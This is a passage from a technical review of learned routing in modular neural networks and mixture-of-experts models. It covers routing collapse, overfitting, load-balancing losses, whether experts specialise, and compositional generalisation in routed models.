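A low H_b indicates collapse, but an undecided router can also have a high H_b, so a good router needs a low Hₐ too. The difference H_b − Hₐ measures how much the choice of module depends on the input. It is 0.69 for the router that divides the inputs, 0.06 for the one that leans one way, and 0 for the other two. Kirsch and colleagues checked the measures on data from two clusters, where the correct output was the input rotated in one cluster and rescaled in the other. With two modules, Hₐ fell to zero and H_b settled near log 2 ≈ 0.69, because each module handled one cluster.

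Current work on mixtures of experts uses variants of H_b. *MoRE* (2026) computes each expert's share of the tokens over the whole training set and divides the entropy of those shares by log M, so an even load scores 1 for any number of experts. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) instead computes the entropy of whole paths, which can expose a problem that per-layer entropy misses. For example, if two layers have two experts each, and every token that takes expert 1 in the first layer also takes expert 1 in the second, both layers can be perfectly balanced while the model uses only two of its four paths.

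Good scores on all of these measures still don't prove that the modules do different jobs. A router that assigned each input to a module by a fixed random code would score perfectly on both Hₐ and H_b.

### Overfitting

A router that can treat every input differently can also memorise. Rosenbaum and colleagues show this with three modules that multiply their input by 3, 0.1 and 0.8, and a router that can chain up to three of them. There are 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 paths. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so these paths give 19 different slopes:

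- one module: 3, 0.1, 0.8
- two modules: 9, 2.4, 0.64, 0.3, 0.08, 0.01
- three modules: 27, 7.2, 1.92, 0.9, 0.512, 0.24, 0.064, 0.03, 0.008, 0.001

Suppose three modules multiply their input by 3, 0.1 and 0.8, and the data follow y = 0.3x plus noise. Applying the 3 and 0.1 modules in sequence gives the correct slope. But if a training point at x = 1 has y = 0.5, that path misses it by 0.2, while applying the 0.8 module three times misses it by only 0.012. A router that takes x as input can learn to use the second path around x = 1. The model will then predict about 0.54 for a new input at x = 1.05, where the right answer is 0.315. Even with only three module parameters, it has fitted noise that a single straight line would have averaged out.

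An ordinary network changes its output gradually as the input changes, and Rosenbaum and colleagues suspect that this smoothness is part of why such networks generalise. Routing breaks the smoothness because two nearby inputs can take quite different paths. Interference between examples is usually a nuisance, but it offers some protection against noise. When all examples train the same parameters, no single noisy point can pull them far.

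The 2019 study showed the effect on a language task, using a model that encoded each sentence as a sequence. The routed and unrouted versions both exceeded 99.5% accuracy in training, but the routed one did about 10% worse on test data. Mixture-of-experts models have shown related weaknesses. Ruder and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that routing each token separately hurt performance on text from outside the training domain, and a 2021 finding that gains in pretraining did not always carry over to fine-tuning.

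### Too rigid or too flexible

A router can collapse by separating its inputs too little or overfit by separating them too finely. In the extreme case of collapse, all inputs share one path and the model underfits, while an overfitting router can give each training example its own path. Rosenbaum and colleagues call the difficulty of finding the best setting between these errors the flexibility dilemma, and they argue that any model that can treat examples differently faces it.

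Remedies are hard to judge because a change that prevents collapse usually gives the router more freedom to overfit. For example, Kirsch and colleagues' alternating training avoided collapse without any diversity reward, but its router still overfitted on CIFAR-10.

### Modules that learn at different speeds

If the modules have different designs, the router also has to predict how good each will become. Suppose one module's accuracy rises quickly towards 70%, following 0.7(1 − e^(−n/100)) after n updates, and another's rises slowly towards 90%, following 0.9(1 − e^(−n/500)). After 100 updates each, they score 44% and 16%. The slower module needs about 750 updates to catch up, which takes about 15,000 steps if the router sends it only 5% of the examples. Each time the router tries the slower module, it also disturbs the training of the other modules on the path. Architecture search can train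 each candidate to completion before comparing them, whereas a router has to choose while the modules are still learning. Rosenbaum and colleagues regard this as an open problem.

Using different kinds of module can still improve results. In *Diversity and Depth in Per-Example Routing Models*, Ramachandran and Le (2019) gave the router modules with different architectures and cut the error rate of a strong baseline by 35% on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Rosenbaum and colleagues suggest that such modules may also limit overfitting, since the router can no longer fit every small region with the same kind of function. In the same 2019 paper, making the routed part of the network deeper did not bring a similar benefit, and the deeper network was hard to train with existing routing techniques.

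### Theories that cover only part of the problem

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, which has a fixed set of actions. If each module is an action, training the modules changes what the actions do, and the usual guarantees no longer apply. The 2017 routing networks treat the router as several agents in a game, which allows for a changing environment but doesn't account for how the modules' training interferes with the router's.

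Rosenbaum and colleagues identify two cases in which training the router and modules together has a firmer theoretical basis. In the first, Gumbel-softmax or a similar method lets backpropagation train both by the same rule. In the second, the whole network is an agent that learns from rewards, so REINFORCE can train the modules too, and an existing theory of "coagent" networks covers both router and modules. Neither case applies to an image classifier that learns its modules from a loss and its router from a reward.

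Newer theory also covers parts of the problem. Xu and colleagues analyse routers and experts that learn together, but their results on long-run behaviour assume a common target for all inputs. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) describes only one possible way a balanced router can become imbalanced.

### The 2019 experiments

Rosenbaum and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-100, with its 20 natural groups as tasks, and on the Stanford Corpus of Implicatives, which is used to test whether a model can tell what a sentence implies. For example, "Ed managed to leave" implies that Ed left, and "Ed didn't manage to leave" implies that he didn't. The model chooses among three answers, and the class of the verb serves as the task label. They did not search extensively for good settings, so the broad patterns are more reliable than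 small differences.

With task labels, Q-learning and advantage learning beat every policy-gradient method, including Gumbel-softmax and RELAX, and the gap grew with the number of routed layers. This is probably because of how the methods explore. When two modules are almost equally good for a task, a policy-gradient router gives each a probability near one half and keeps switching between them, so the task's examples train both and interfere with whatever else those modules do. A Q-learning router picks the slightly better one except when it explores. In a test of this explanation, REINFORCE behaved more like Q-learning when it was made to pick its most probable module more often, with a correction for the changed sampling. The best policy-gradient method was the Weighted Policy Learner, which also tends to stick with its current choice.

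A plain reward of ±1 again beat the negative of the loss. Besides the distorting effect of outliers, Rosenbaum and colleagues suggest that the loss-based reward makes the modules' values more alike, so small updates keep changing which module ranks first. On the language task, accuracy fluctuated widely under the loss-based reward.

Without labels, results depended heavily on the router's design.

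| Router without task labels | Result |
|---|---|
| One router for all steps, free to choose the depth | About chance on CIFAR-100; 0% on the language task, where guessing gives 33% |
| One router, fixed depth, CIFAR-100 | Q-learning and advantage learning made some progress; RELAX was stable but collapsed completely |
| One router per layer, CIFAR-100 | Only Q-learning and advantage learning learned without collapsing |
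| A dispatcher with several table-based routers, CIFAR-100 | All methods collapsed completely except the Weighted Policy Learner and advantage learning, but accuracy matched an unrouted network |

The model scored 0% because it kept choosing a fourth answer that existed only for technical reasons. The routers with a fixed depth or one network per layer, which ended about 30% below those with labels, also did worse than an unrouted network. The dispatcher's result shows that collapse doesn't always ruin performance. A fully collapsed router sends every input down one path, so it is effectively a monolithic network and can do as well as one if training is stable, but the extra modules are wasted.

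### Remedies and what they cost

**Changing the router's learning rate.** Rosenbaum and colleagues found that lowering the router's learning rate often stabilised early training, since it gives the modules time to become different before the router commits. Ruder and colleagues report that other researchers have instead made the router learn faster than the modules, so that it learns how the tasks are related first. Both approaches have worked, so the best rate probably depends on the problem, and designers have to tune it.

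**Ordering the examples.** A curriculum starts with easy examples and adds harder ones. In a 2019 study by Michael Chang and colleagues, it stabilised a single router with no labels, where the designs in the table above failed. It works only if someone can rank the data by difficulty, and many datasets have no natural order.

**Forced exploration and diversity rewards.** A router can pick modules at random before it starts learning. This trains every module, but on a random mix of examples, which delays specialisation. Another option is to reward the router throughout training for using rarely chosen modules. On the language task, these rewards mainly sped up learning. They did not change the entropy of the router's choices, so the benefit did not come from greater diversity. The researchers suggest reducing the reward to zero once training is stable.

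**Load balancing.** Large mixture-of-experts models usually add a term to the loss, which *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives as

L = αN Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that went to expert i, Pᵢ is the router's average probability for that expert, and α sets the strength. With four experts, the term equals α if the load is even and 4α if one expert takes everything. Because fᵢ is a count, the gradient flows only through Pᵢ and pushes hardest against the busiest expert.

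The balancing term is meant both to prevent collapse and to keep the hardware evenly busy, and the survey points out that these goals can conflict. Some experts may need more tokens than others because their speciality is common. If α is too large, the term interferes with learning to predict text. It also acts only on total loads. Xu and colleagues note that loads can be balanced while each input has nearly all its probability on one expert, with little chance of reaching a better one.

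Newer designs balance the load in other ways. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model* describes one design that adds a small bias to each expert's score and adjusts it according to recent load, and another in which experts choose tokens instead of tokens choosing experts. It also cites Mouzouni, who analysed published models and argues that the need for balance changes during training: the load first evens out, then experts specialise, and late in training the balance loosens in favour of quality.

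Task labels were the most effective remedy in the 2019 experiments. They reduce the router's problem to a few cases and prevent it from fitting noise in individual inputs, which addresses collapse, overfitting and early instability. Ruder and colleagues report that other side information, such as the genre of a text, also makes routing more robust than relying on the examples themselves. However, routing by task label treats every example of a task alike, and someone has to supply labels that divide the data usefully, which is much of what the router was supposed to do.

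### Repairing collapse without improving accuracy

Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026), in *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, tested whether fixing routing collapse improves results. Their model uses words, sound and motion-capture data to classify recorded speech as angry, sad, neutral or excited. Its final part has seven experts, soft routing and no load balancing. One version combined the three kinds of data in a weighted sum before they reached the experts, while the other first used attention to exchange information between them. They trained each version with six random seeds.

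| | Weighted sum | With attention |
|---|---|---|
| Effective experts per utterance (of 7) | 1.88 | 3.25 |
| Accuracy, mean of six runs | 66.5% | 67.8% |
| Accuracy, lowest to highest run | 58.2–71.6% | 59.3–70.9% |

Attention spread the router's weight over more experts and, in the run the researchers examined closely, sent different emotions to different experts. Accuracy barely changed, and it differed much less between the versions than between seeds. The most accurate run of the weighted-sum version was also the most collapsed of those with routing data. The researchers conclude that the experts had not learned complementary skills, and suggest that spreading 3,838 training examples over more experts left each with too little to learn from.

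The headline measure, effective experts per utterance, is weaker evidence of collapse than it looks. It is a version of Hₐ, and a router that gave each emotion its own expert would score 1, lower than the supposedly collapsed router. The load figures are more convincing. In the worst run of the weighted-sum version, two experts received the highest weight for 99.1% of test utterances and three never did. The accuracy result is also limited, because six runs per version can rule out a gain of more than about seven points but not one of two or three, and because the attention changed the experts' inputs as well as the router's. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz recommend reporting routing statistics as a diagnostic, and caution that load-balancing terms designed for large language models may not help when data are scarce.

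## Whether learned modules specialise

Hussamuddin and Fayyaz's speech models could spread their inputs over more experts without becoming more accurate. It is hard to tell whether those experts divided the work badly, because nobody knows how angry and sad recordings should be divided among seven experts. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) trained about 20,000 models on data they generated from their own rules, so they knew the right division in advance.

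### Data with a known division

Each dataset mixes between 2 and 32 rules. In the simplest kind, an example consists of two random inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a tag c that names one of the rules. The target is

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

and every rule has its own α and β. The other two kinds are sequences. In one, the tag at each step selects the linear update that a hidden state goes through. In the other, it determines which positions in the sequence to look up and how to combine their values. The researchers matched the modules to the data, using feed-forward networks, recurrent networks and attention layers. A modular model always had as many modules as the data had rules, so a perfect division would give each rule its own module.

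| Model | How it weights its modules |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | One large network reads the inputs and the tag, so there is nothing to weight |
| Modular | Each module computes its own score from the inputs and the tag |
| Modular-op | A router computes the weights from the tag alone |
| GT-Modular ("ground truth") | The tag picks the module directly, one per rule |

Modular and Modular-op use soft routing, so backpropagation trains their weights without the difficulties of discrete choices. Given enough capacity, each type in the table can compute everything that the types below it can. If GT-Modular does better, it is probably because training finds better solutions when it doesn't also have to find how to divide the task among the modules.

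To measure collapse, let R be the number of rules, all equally common, and let p(m) be the average weight of module m. Then

Collapse-Worst = 1 − R · minₘ p(m).

This is 0 when the least used module has its fair share of the weight and 1 when no input uses it. A companion measure, Collapse-Avg, covers the under-use of all the modules together. To measure specialisation, Mittal and colleagues look at how much the rule r reveals about the module:

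Inverse mutual information = 1 − (1/log R) Σ p(m, r) log [p(m, r) / (p(m) p(r))].

This is 0 when each rule has its own module and 1 when the module has nothing to do with the rule.

Suppose there are two rules. Rule 1 always uses module 1, and rule 2 splits its weight evenly between the two modules. Module 1 then has an average weight of 0.75 and module 2 has 0.25, so Collapse-Worst is 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The sum in the second formula is

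0.5 log(0.5/0.375) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.375) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.125) ≈ 0.216.

Dividing by log 2 ≈ 0.693 and subtracting from 1 gives an inverse mutual information of about 0.69.

| Router, two rules and two modules | Collapse-Worst | Inverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| One module per rule | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 1 on module 1, rule 2 split evenly | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Both rules split evenly | 0 | 1 |
| Both rules on module 1 | 1 | 1 |

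Inverse mutual information also detects a router that uses a fixed random code, which Kirsch and colleagues' entropy measures miss. Such a router would score close to 1 because its choices do not depend on the rules. However, computing the measure requires knowing the rules.

Mittal and colleagues also use two other specialisation measures. Alignment compares the weights each rule gives to each module with the nearest one-to-one assignment. In the worked case, the entries differ from that assignment by 1 in total, before normalisation. Adaptation varies how common the rules are and checks whether the modules' loads change to match. If rule 1 falls to 20% of the data, the loads become 0.6 and 0.4. The measure pairs rules with modules by size, so it compares 0.2 with 0.4 and 0.8 with 0.6, a total difference of 0.4. But this pairs rule 1 with module 2, which rule 1 never uses. Pairing rule 1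 with module 1 and rule 2 with module 2 would give 0.8, so Adaptation can make a router look more specialised than it is.

GT-Modular performed best in most of the comparisons, with a substantial lead when there were many rules. When there were only a few, monolithic networks often did about as well and sometimes better. GT-Modular also learned faster, and the benefit extended to inputs unlike the training data, such as numbers with a wider spread or sequences of a different length.

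Training rarely produced this division without help. The Modular type usually beat the monolithic one, but often by a small margin, and its collapse and specialisation both got worse as the number of rules grew. Modular-op did somewhat better on collapse but only marginally better on specialisation, even though its router had little more to learn than a lookup table from tags to modules. The tag plays the same role as the task labels that helped most in Rosenbaum and colleagues' experiments, but it was not enough here, probably because the feedback that causes collapse still operates.

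The benchmark favoured modular models in some ways. Every training step used fresh data, so the routers could not overfit, and the researchers knew how many modules the problem needed, which designers of real systems do not. But the researchers did not tune each model's settings or add a load-balancing term, so better training might close part of the gap to GT-Modular.

*Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (Rokah, Veress and colleagues, 2026), a small image study, fits the result for few rules. It replaced the last part of a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight experts and added a load-balancing term. Most experts came to handle one or two of the ten classes. Accuracy rose only from 87.9% to about 88.2%, a gain that might disappear with a different random seed. The version that ran two experts per image took about 50% longer per batch on a GPU than the plain network.

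### Modules inside ordinary networks

If monolithic networks can handle a few rules, they may have developed modules of their own. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested this by searching trained networks for the weights each function needs. They froze a network's weights, gave each one an on/off switch, and trained the switches on one part of the task, with a penalty that turns off weights not needed for that part. The switches are binary because rescaling the weights might build a new function instead of finding an existing one. The gradients come from the straight-through Gumbel method, which is also used to train hard routers.

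Researchers looked at whether networks use different weights for different functions and reuse the same weights when they perform the same function twice, as a modular network should.

To test the first property, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100, with the same input and output units for both operations. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped less in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers, so there was some specialisation. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

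For the second property, the network had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. One adder is enough for both, since the operation and the range of numbers are identical. The feed-forward network received one pair at a time so that it could use the same weights for both. The table gives its accuracy in per cent; guessing would score 1.

| Weights left on | a + b | c + d |
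|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 |
| Only those needed for a + b | 100 | 1 |
| All except those needed for a + b | 20 | 94 |

The network had learned addition separately for each sum. A recurrent network separated the two sums even more cleanly. Without the weights for a + b, it scored 2% on that sum and 100% on the other. Comparing this test with the first, Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks share weights mainly where functions share inputs and outputs, and hardly at all because the functions are similar.

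The researchers found the same pattern when a network learned a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were shuffled. They left the first layer free to change, so the network could have learned to undo each shuffle there and reused its later layers. Instead, it used new weights for each task until it ran out. It shared the later layers only when the researchers gave the switches for previously used weights a higher initial probability of being on (0.88, against 0.27 for unused weights).

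Csordás and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks are bad at routing. To reuse one adder for two pairs of numbers, a network has to bring both pairs to it in the same format and send the results to different places. The same weights that move the data also transform it, so the two pairs tend to arrive in different formats. This is an argument for building routers in, since a router moves data without changing it.

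Duplicated functions also matter for generalisation. In one experiment, networks learned to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves, with every combination in the training data. The researchers then trained a mask on a subset that contained "jump" but not its combinations with other words. The subset was enough to establish all the rules, but the masked network did badly on the missing combinations. The original network had therefore used separate weights for them, although they follow the same rules. Masks trained on easy mathematics problems also failed on harder problems of the same kind.

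Image classifiers had class-specific weights too. When the researchers removed the weights that only one CIFAR-10 class needed, accuracy fell sharply on that class and barely changed on the others. With the airplane weights removed, the network often classified airplanes as birds or ships, probably because all three tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

All of these networks were small. A mask also identifies only one set of weights that suffices, and there may be others. The test with inverted masks partly addresses this second limitation, because the remaining weights can do the other sum but not the original one.

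### When structure produces specialisation

A designer can also divide a network into separate modules and hope that each takes on its own function. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) tested this with two recurrent modules of 25 neurons each. Each module received one handwritten digit, and the correct answer depended on that digit and on whether the other module's digit had the same parity. Ideally, each module would recognise its own digit and the two would exchange a single bit.

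The experimenters controlled the fraction p of possible connections between the modules that were active. A standard measure of structural modularity is then

Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

which has a maximum of 0.5 when the modules are disconnected. Network scientists would call a network with Q = 0.4 very modular, and it corresponds to about 11% of the connections. At that level the modules were only weakly specialised. Specialisation rose sharply only when almost all of the connections were gone. The result held for three measures: how well a separate network could read each digit from a module's activity, how much accuracy fell when the researchers silenced a module, and how a module's activity changed as one digit varied.

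The modules did not specialise when the two digits were often equal, since knowing one digit revealed much about the other. Specialisation was strongest when neurons and connections were scarce. If both modules saw both digits, they divided the work only when each was too small to recognise both digits by itself.

These networks have no router and their modules are tiny, but the findings give a plausible reason why experts in a large model might not specialise. Each expert has ample capacity, and nothing prevents it from learning what other experts have already learned.

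### Load balancing against specialisation

The largest routed models in use are mixture-of-experts language models. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, write the output of such a layer for a token with activation x as

out(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ Eᵢ(x) + Σⱼ Sⱼ(x), with p = softmax(Wx)

where W is the router's matrix and the first sum covers only the k experts with the largest weights. The Sⱼ are shared experts, which run for every token. Some models leave them out, and some divide the k chosen weights by their total, as in the earlier top-2 example.

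Training usually adds the balancing loss from the previous section, αN Σ fᵢPᵢ, where fᵢ is expert i's share of the tokens and Pᵢ its average probability. Its effect on specialisation depends on how many tokens go into the averages. Suppose a layer has four experts and a batch holds a recipe and a computer program of equal length. The recipe's tokens split evenly between experts 1 and 2, and the program's between experts 3 and 4, and the average probabilities match these shares. If the loss is computed over both documents, every expert has a quarter of the load and the loss is at its minimum, α. If it is computed on the recipe alone, the loads are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the loss is 4α(0.25 + 0.25) = 2α, so it pushes the recipe's tokens towards the experts that handle programs.

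Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, point out that many public training frameworks balance the load on each device separately, and that a device often holds a single sequence at a time. They built a test from Wikipedia text in eight languages with different scripts, including Thai, Hebrew and Korean, so that they could compare the experts' specialisation with a sensible division by language. The model has 32 experts and runs four per token, so each language could have four of its own. They measure specialisation by routing purity, which is the largest share of an expert's tokens that comes from one language, averaged over the experts.

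Across 98 training configurations, balancing over a single sequence meant that higher purity came with less even use of the experts. Balancing over more sequences, up to 64, improved this trade-off, and models that did well on both measures predicted text better. The balancing method mattered much less than the number of sequences. The loss above, small biases on each expert's score, and two algorithms that assign tokens evenly all worked well when they balanced over enough sequences.

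Capping the number of tokens that an expert may process undid the benefit. Models with such a cap drop the excess tokens, so they need even loads within each small group of sequences. The researchers compared balancing scopes again on a model with 9.6 billion parameters and ordinary training data. Its experts were equally busy at every scope, but a larger scope gave better predictions, especially on specialised text such as mathematics.

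### What makes an expert run

Researchers have mostly failed to find experts that specialise in domains such as medicine or French, although such specialisation is the usual explanation for the success of mixture-of-experts models. *Mixtral of Experts*, which describes an early open model of this kind, reports no obvious link between a text's topic and the experts the model used. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) proposes that an expert instead covers a collection of narrow, unrelated features.

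The researchers studied OLMoE, which runs 8 of 64 experts per token, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which runs 4 of 32. They broke activations into features using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few items from a long list, where each item ideally stands for one concept. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. A language model described each feature, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.

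An expert's 20 features would fall into one cluster if it served a single domain, and into about 16.6 clusters if they were drawn at random. The average was 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, so experts are more coherent than chance but only about a third of the way from chance to a single domain. One expert responded both to C preprocessor directives and to spices and herbs.

The exact figure depends on how the language model worded its descriptions and on the choice of 50 clusters, and it comes from one late layer of each model. A stronger result is that an expert's features predict routing better than its most frequent tokens do. The researchers turned each expert's features into a written explanation and asked another language model to predict from it whether the router would pick the expert in new passages. On gpt-oss-20b, the F1 score was 0.49, compared with 0.30 for a list of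 the expert's most frequent tokens and 0.26 for always guessing yes. On OLMoE, it was 0.60, compared with 0.34 for the token list. Much of the routing remains unexplained.

Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons for the mixtures. The first is that topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other, so training favours grouping spices with C code rather than with cookery. The second is that load balancing over small batches spreads each topic over many experts.

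Other groups have pruned half of a model's experts while keeping most of its coding ability, and have found experts that fire mainly on particular languages. Lasy and colleagues reply that such results show only that an expert takes part in a task, and that it may also do many other things. For example, Spanish may account for only a small share of the activations of an expert that often fires on Spanish.

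### Experts that work without the rest

If the mixtures come partly from training choices, different choices should produce different experts. Wang and colleagues tested this with EMO, a model that restricts all the tokens in a document to the same pool of experts. To form the pool, the router averages its probabilities over the document and keeps the d experts with the highest averages. It then selects k experts from the pool for each token.

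For example, suppose there are four experts, the pool holds two and each token uses one. A document has two tokens, with routing probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4). The averages are (0.3, 0.3, 0.15, 0.25), so the pool is experts 1 and 2. Without the pool, the second token would use expert 4. Within the pool, its probabilities become 0.25 and 0.75, so it uses expert 2.

The pool size varies at random from document to document, because a model trained with one size works badly with any other. The researchers balanced the load across many devices, since balancing it within a few documents worked against the pools and made training unstable. The documents have no topic labels, so their boundaries are the only hint about what belongs together.

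EMO has 128 experts per layer, including one shared expert, and runs 8 of the routed ones for each token. The researchers trained it on a trillion tokens alongside a standard model of the same design. They then deleted all but the experts most relevant to a subject, such as physics or history. A handful of example questions was enough to choose them.

| Share of experts kept | Drop in accuracy, EMO | Drop in accuracy, standard model |
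|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

The experts in EMO and the standard model also specialised differently. When the researchers clustered tokens by their routing, the standard model's clusters were grammatical categories such as prepositions and definite articles, while EMO's were topics such as health, film reviews and US politics. A more elaborate method of choosing which experts to keep did not make the standard model modular, so the modularity has to come from training.

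The full EMO scored slightly lower than the standard model on four of five groups of tests, for example 12.0% against 13.9% on school mathematics problems, and slightly higher on the fifth, though Wang and colleagues describe it as matching the standard model. Making the experts usable separately therefore seems to reduce accuracy slightly, at least at this size. EMO shows that experts can specialise by subject, and that a standard model's experts don't do so enough to work alone, but it doesn't show that this specialisation makes the whole model better.

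### Learned routing against fixed routing

If standard experts mostly sort tokens by surface features, a router that learns nothing might do nearly as well as a learned one. Stephen Roller and colleagues tested this in 2021 with a hash, a fixed function that assigns every token in the vocabulary to an expert before training. It matched or beat the learned routers they compared it with, and it needed no balancing loss. A token's identity is enough to tell whether it is a preposition or a punctuation mark, so a hash may capture much of what a standard router learns.

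This fits two results from earlier sections. Cui and Jaech succeeded with unlearned routes, and the Qwen model did as well with a frozen router.

How the work is divided among modules can still matter. Falke and colleagues built a reference router that reserves four experts for each of their eight languages. It beat every learned router they tested when it fixed the routes of only about half of the tokens, those that a separate classifier could most confidently assign to a language, and let the model learn the routes for the rest. Fixing the routes of every token gave the worst results, because digits, punctuation and names occur in all eight languages.

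A fixed route can beat learned ones if it encodes a good division, as in Mittal and colleagues' benchmark, and training doesn't reliably find that division. However, the reference router had language labels and the languages had different scripts, so the split was unusually clean. The test model also had only one layer and 270 million parameters. No one has a comparable reference for ordinary training data, where the right division is unknown.

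### Theorems and their assumptions

Recent theory asks how much routing could help, whether a good division can exist inside a model and whether training can find it.

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, compare a router with an average whose weights are the same for every input. Their simplest case uses experts that each return a constant. A fixed average of constants is still a constant, whereas a router can give different constants in different regions. Suppose the inputs have d coordinates between 0 and 1, and the target function never changes faster than a rate L. The worst-case error of the fixed average is L√d/2, provided the function's allowed range is wide enough. With M experts, of which K run, the worst-case error is at most

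L√d / (2⌊(M/K)^(1/d)⌋)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For one coordinate, L = 1 and four experts of which one runs, the bound falls from 0.5 to 0.125. With ten coordinates, halving it takes M/K = 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The bound therefore guarantees little for language models, whose activations have thousands of coordinates, though the true error may be much lower. Elsewhere in the paper, He and colleagues analyse how a router learns while its experts improve. They take the experts' progress as given at each step, which sets aside the problem of training both together.

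*A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves, by construction, that a one-layer transformer can send each task to its own expert. Each task combines sentence templates with a table of facts. One might combine "… is in …" with pairs such as Paris and France, and another "… is spoken widely in …" with pairs such as Hindi and India. One attention head picks out the template and another the subject, so the router can choose an expert by template and the expert can look up the fact. Each expert's size depends on its own templates and table, not on the number of other tasks. The proof does not establish whether training would find such a solution. In the experiments, losses that gave the router task information produced much clearer matches between tasks and experts than the standard losses did.

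Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, do address training. Their inputs come from several hidden clusters. For an input x in cluster c, the target is

y = f_c(w_c · x) + s_c g(w_g · x) + noise

where each cluster has its own function f_c and direction w_c, and all of them share the function g. The coefficients s_c add up to zero. With two clusters, for example, g could enter with a plus sign in one and a minus sign in the other. The earlier example with the lines y = x and y = −x works in a similar way, since a model that fits both with one slope learns a slope of zero.

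Kawata and colleagues prove that a single two-layer network can miss g entirely. The signal from g nearly cancels over the whole dataset, so the neurons align with the easier cluster functions first and never turn towards g. A routed model can learn everything, in four phases:

1. The experts train while the router stays fixed. Small random differences at the start make each expert better at one cluster than at the others.
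2. The router takes a gradient step that picks up these differences, and so learns to recognise the clusters.
3. The experts start again from random weights and train only on the inputs that the router sends them. Within one cluster, g no longer cancels.
4. A separate optimisation fits the experts' output layers.

Besides this schedule, the theorem requires the clusters to be Gaussian clouds whose centres are far enough apart, and their number to stay fixed as the input dimension grows. For C clusters, the model needs at least about C log C experts, so that each cluster has one that initially favours it. The router also switches midway from running the top expert to running every expert with a non-negative score. Neither the schedule nor these conditions match how companies train language models, where the router and experts learn together from the first step.

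The order of the phases does fit one experimental result. Slowing the router down often stabilised Rosenbaum and colleagues' networks, perhaps because a router can learn a useful division only after the experts have become different from each other. In Kawata and colleagues' experiment, with two clusters and 200 input dimensions, the experts trained for 3.5 million steps before the router began to learn.

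## Solving new combinations of known parts

A specialised module may still work only on the paths used in training. The case for composing modules depends on the model being able to combine them in new ways and still get the right answer, which researchers call systematic generalisation (or compositional generalisation). They measure it by training a model on some combinations of parts and testing it on others, which can be as long as the training combinations or longer.

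### A router that does arithmetic

In *Automatically Composing Representation Transformations as a Means for Generalization*, Chang, Levine and colleagues (2018) trained a model called the compositional recursive learner on arithmetic. The model has to return the last digit of an expression's value, so the answer for 3 + 4 × 7 is 1. Each expression is written in one of five languages, including English, Spanish, Pig Latin and plain numerals, and a label gives the language for the answer.

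Each module is either a reducer, which takes three neighbouring symbols, such as 4 × 7, and returns one, or a translator, which changes every symbol in the expression in the same way. At each step, the router reads the whole expression and the label and decides whether to reduce, translate or stop. It then picks a module and, for a reducer, the three symbols to work on. The modules never receive the label, so they can't learn to do a whole task and have to learn steps that are useful in many tasks.

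The router and the modules start with random parameters. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.01 for each step, so a right answer after 12 steps is worth 0.88. A policy-gradient method trains the router on this reward, and backpropagation trains the modules on the error in the final answer. The training data doesn't include the correct intermediate steps. The curriculum starts with two-term expressions and gradually adds longer ones.

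The researchers printed some of the paths. One comes from a simpler version of the task that uses only numerals, with training on up to 10 terms and tests on 20. After the first eleven reductions, nine terms remained: 6 × 1 × 3 − 4 + 0 + 7 + 4 + 9 + 9. The model finished in eight more reductions, each of which keeps only the last digit of its result:

| Symbols reduced | Result | Terms left |
|---|---|---|
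| 9 + 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 × 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 0 + 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 × 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 8 − 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 + 7 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 + 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 + 8 | 3 | 1 |

The router then stopped with the correct answer, 3. It added the two nines before it multiplied 1 by 3, but this didn't affect the answer because neither nine is part of a multiplication. In another expression, it computed 6 − 3 in 6 − 3 × 5 × 3 before the multiplications, and that one mistake changed the final answer from 0 to 4. Accuracy on these 20-term expressions was about 80%.

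In the version with several languages, the model received a ten-term expression in Pig Latin and had to answer in Spanish. The router reduced the expression to the numeral 6 and then used a translator to turn it into "seis", combining two steps that it had been trained on separately. The researchers had expected each module to specialise in a pair of languages, but most specialised only in the language they produced.

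The training set for this version had 46,200 expressions of two to five terms, about 0.03% of the possible ones, and covered 20 of the 25 pairs of source and target language. The tests used the other five pairs, with expressions of up to ten terms. A recurrent network that mapped the expression straight to its answer failed at ten terms, even with ten times as much data. The routed model did far better, although the gain appeared only about a million training steps after the curriculum had introduced its last expressions. At 100 terms, it was right about 60% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. An expression with 100 terms takes 99 reductions, so if any error made the answer wrong, the model must have got about 99.5% of its reductions right.

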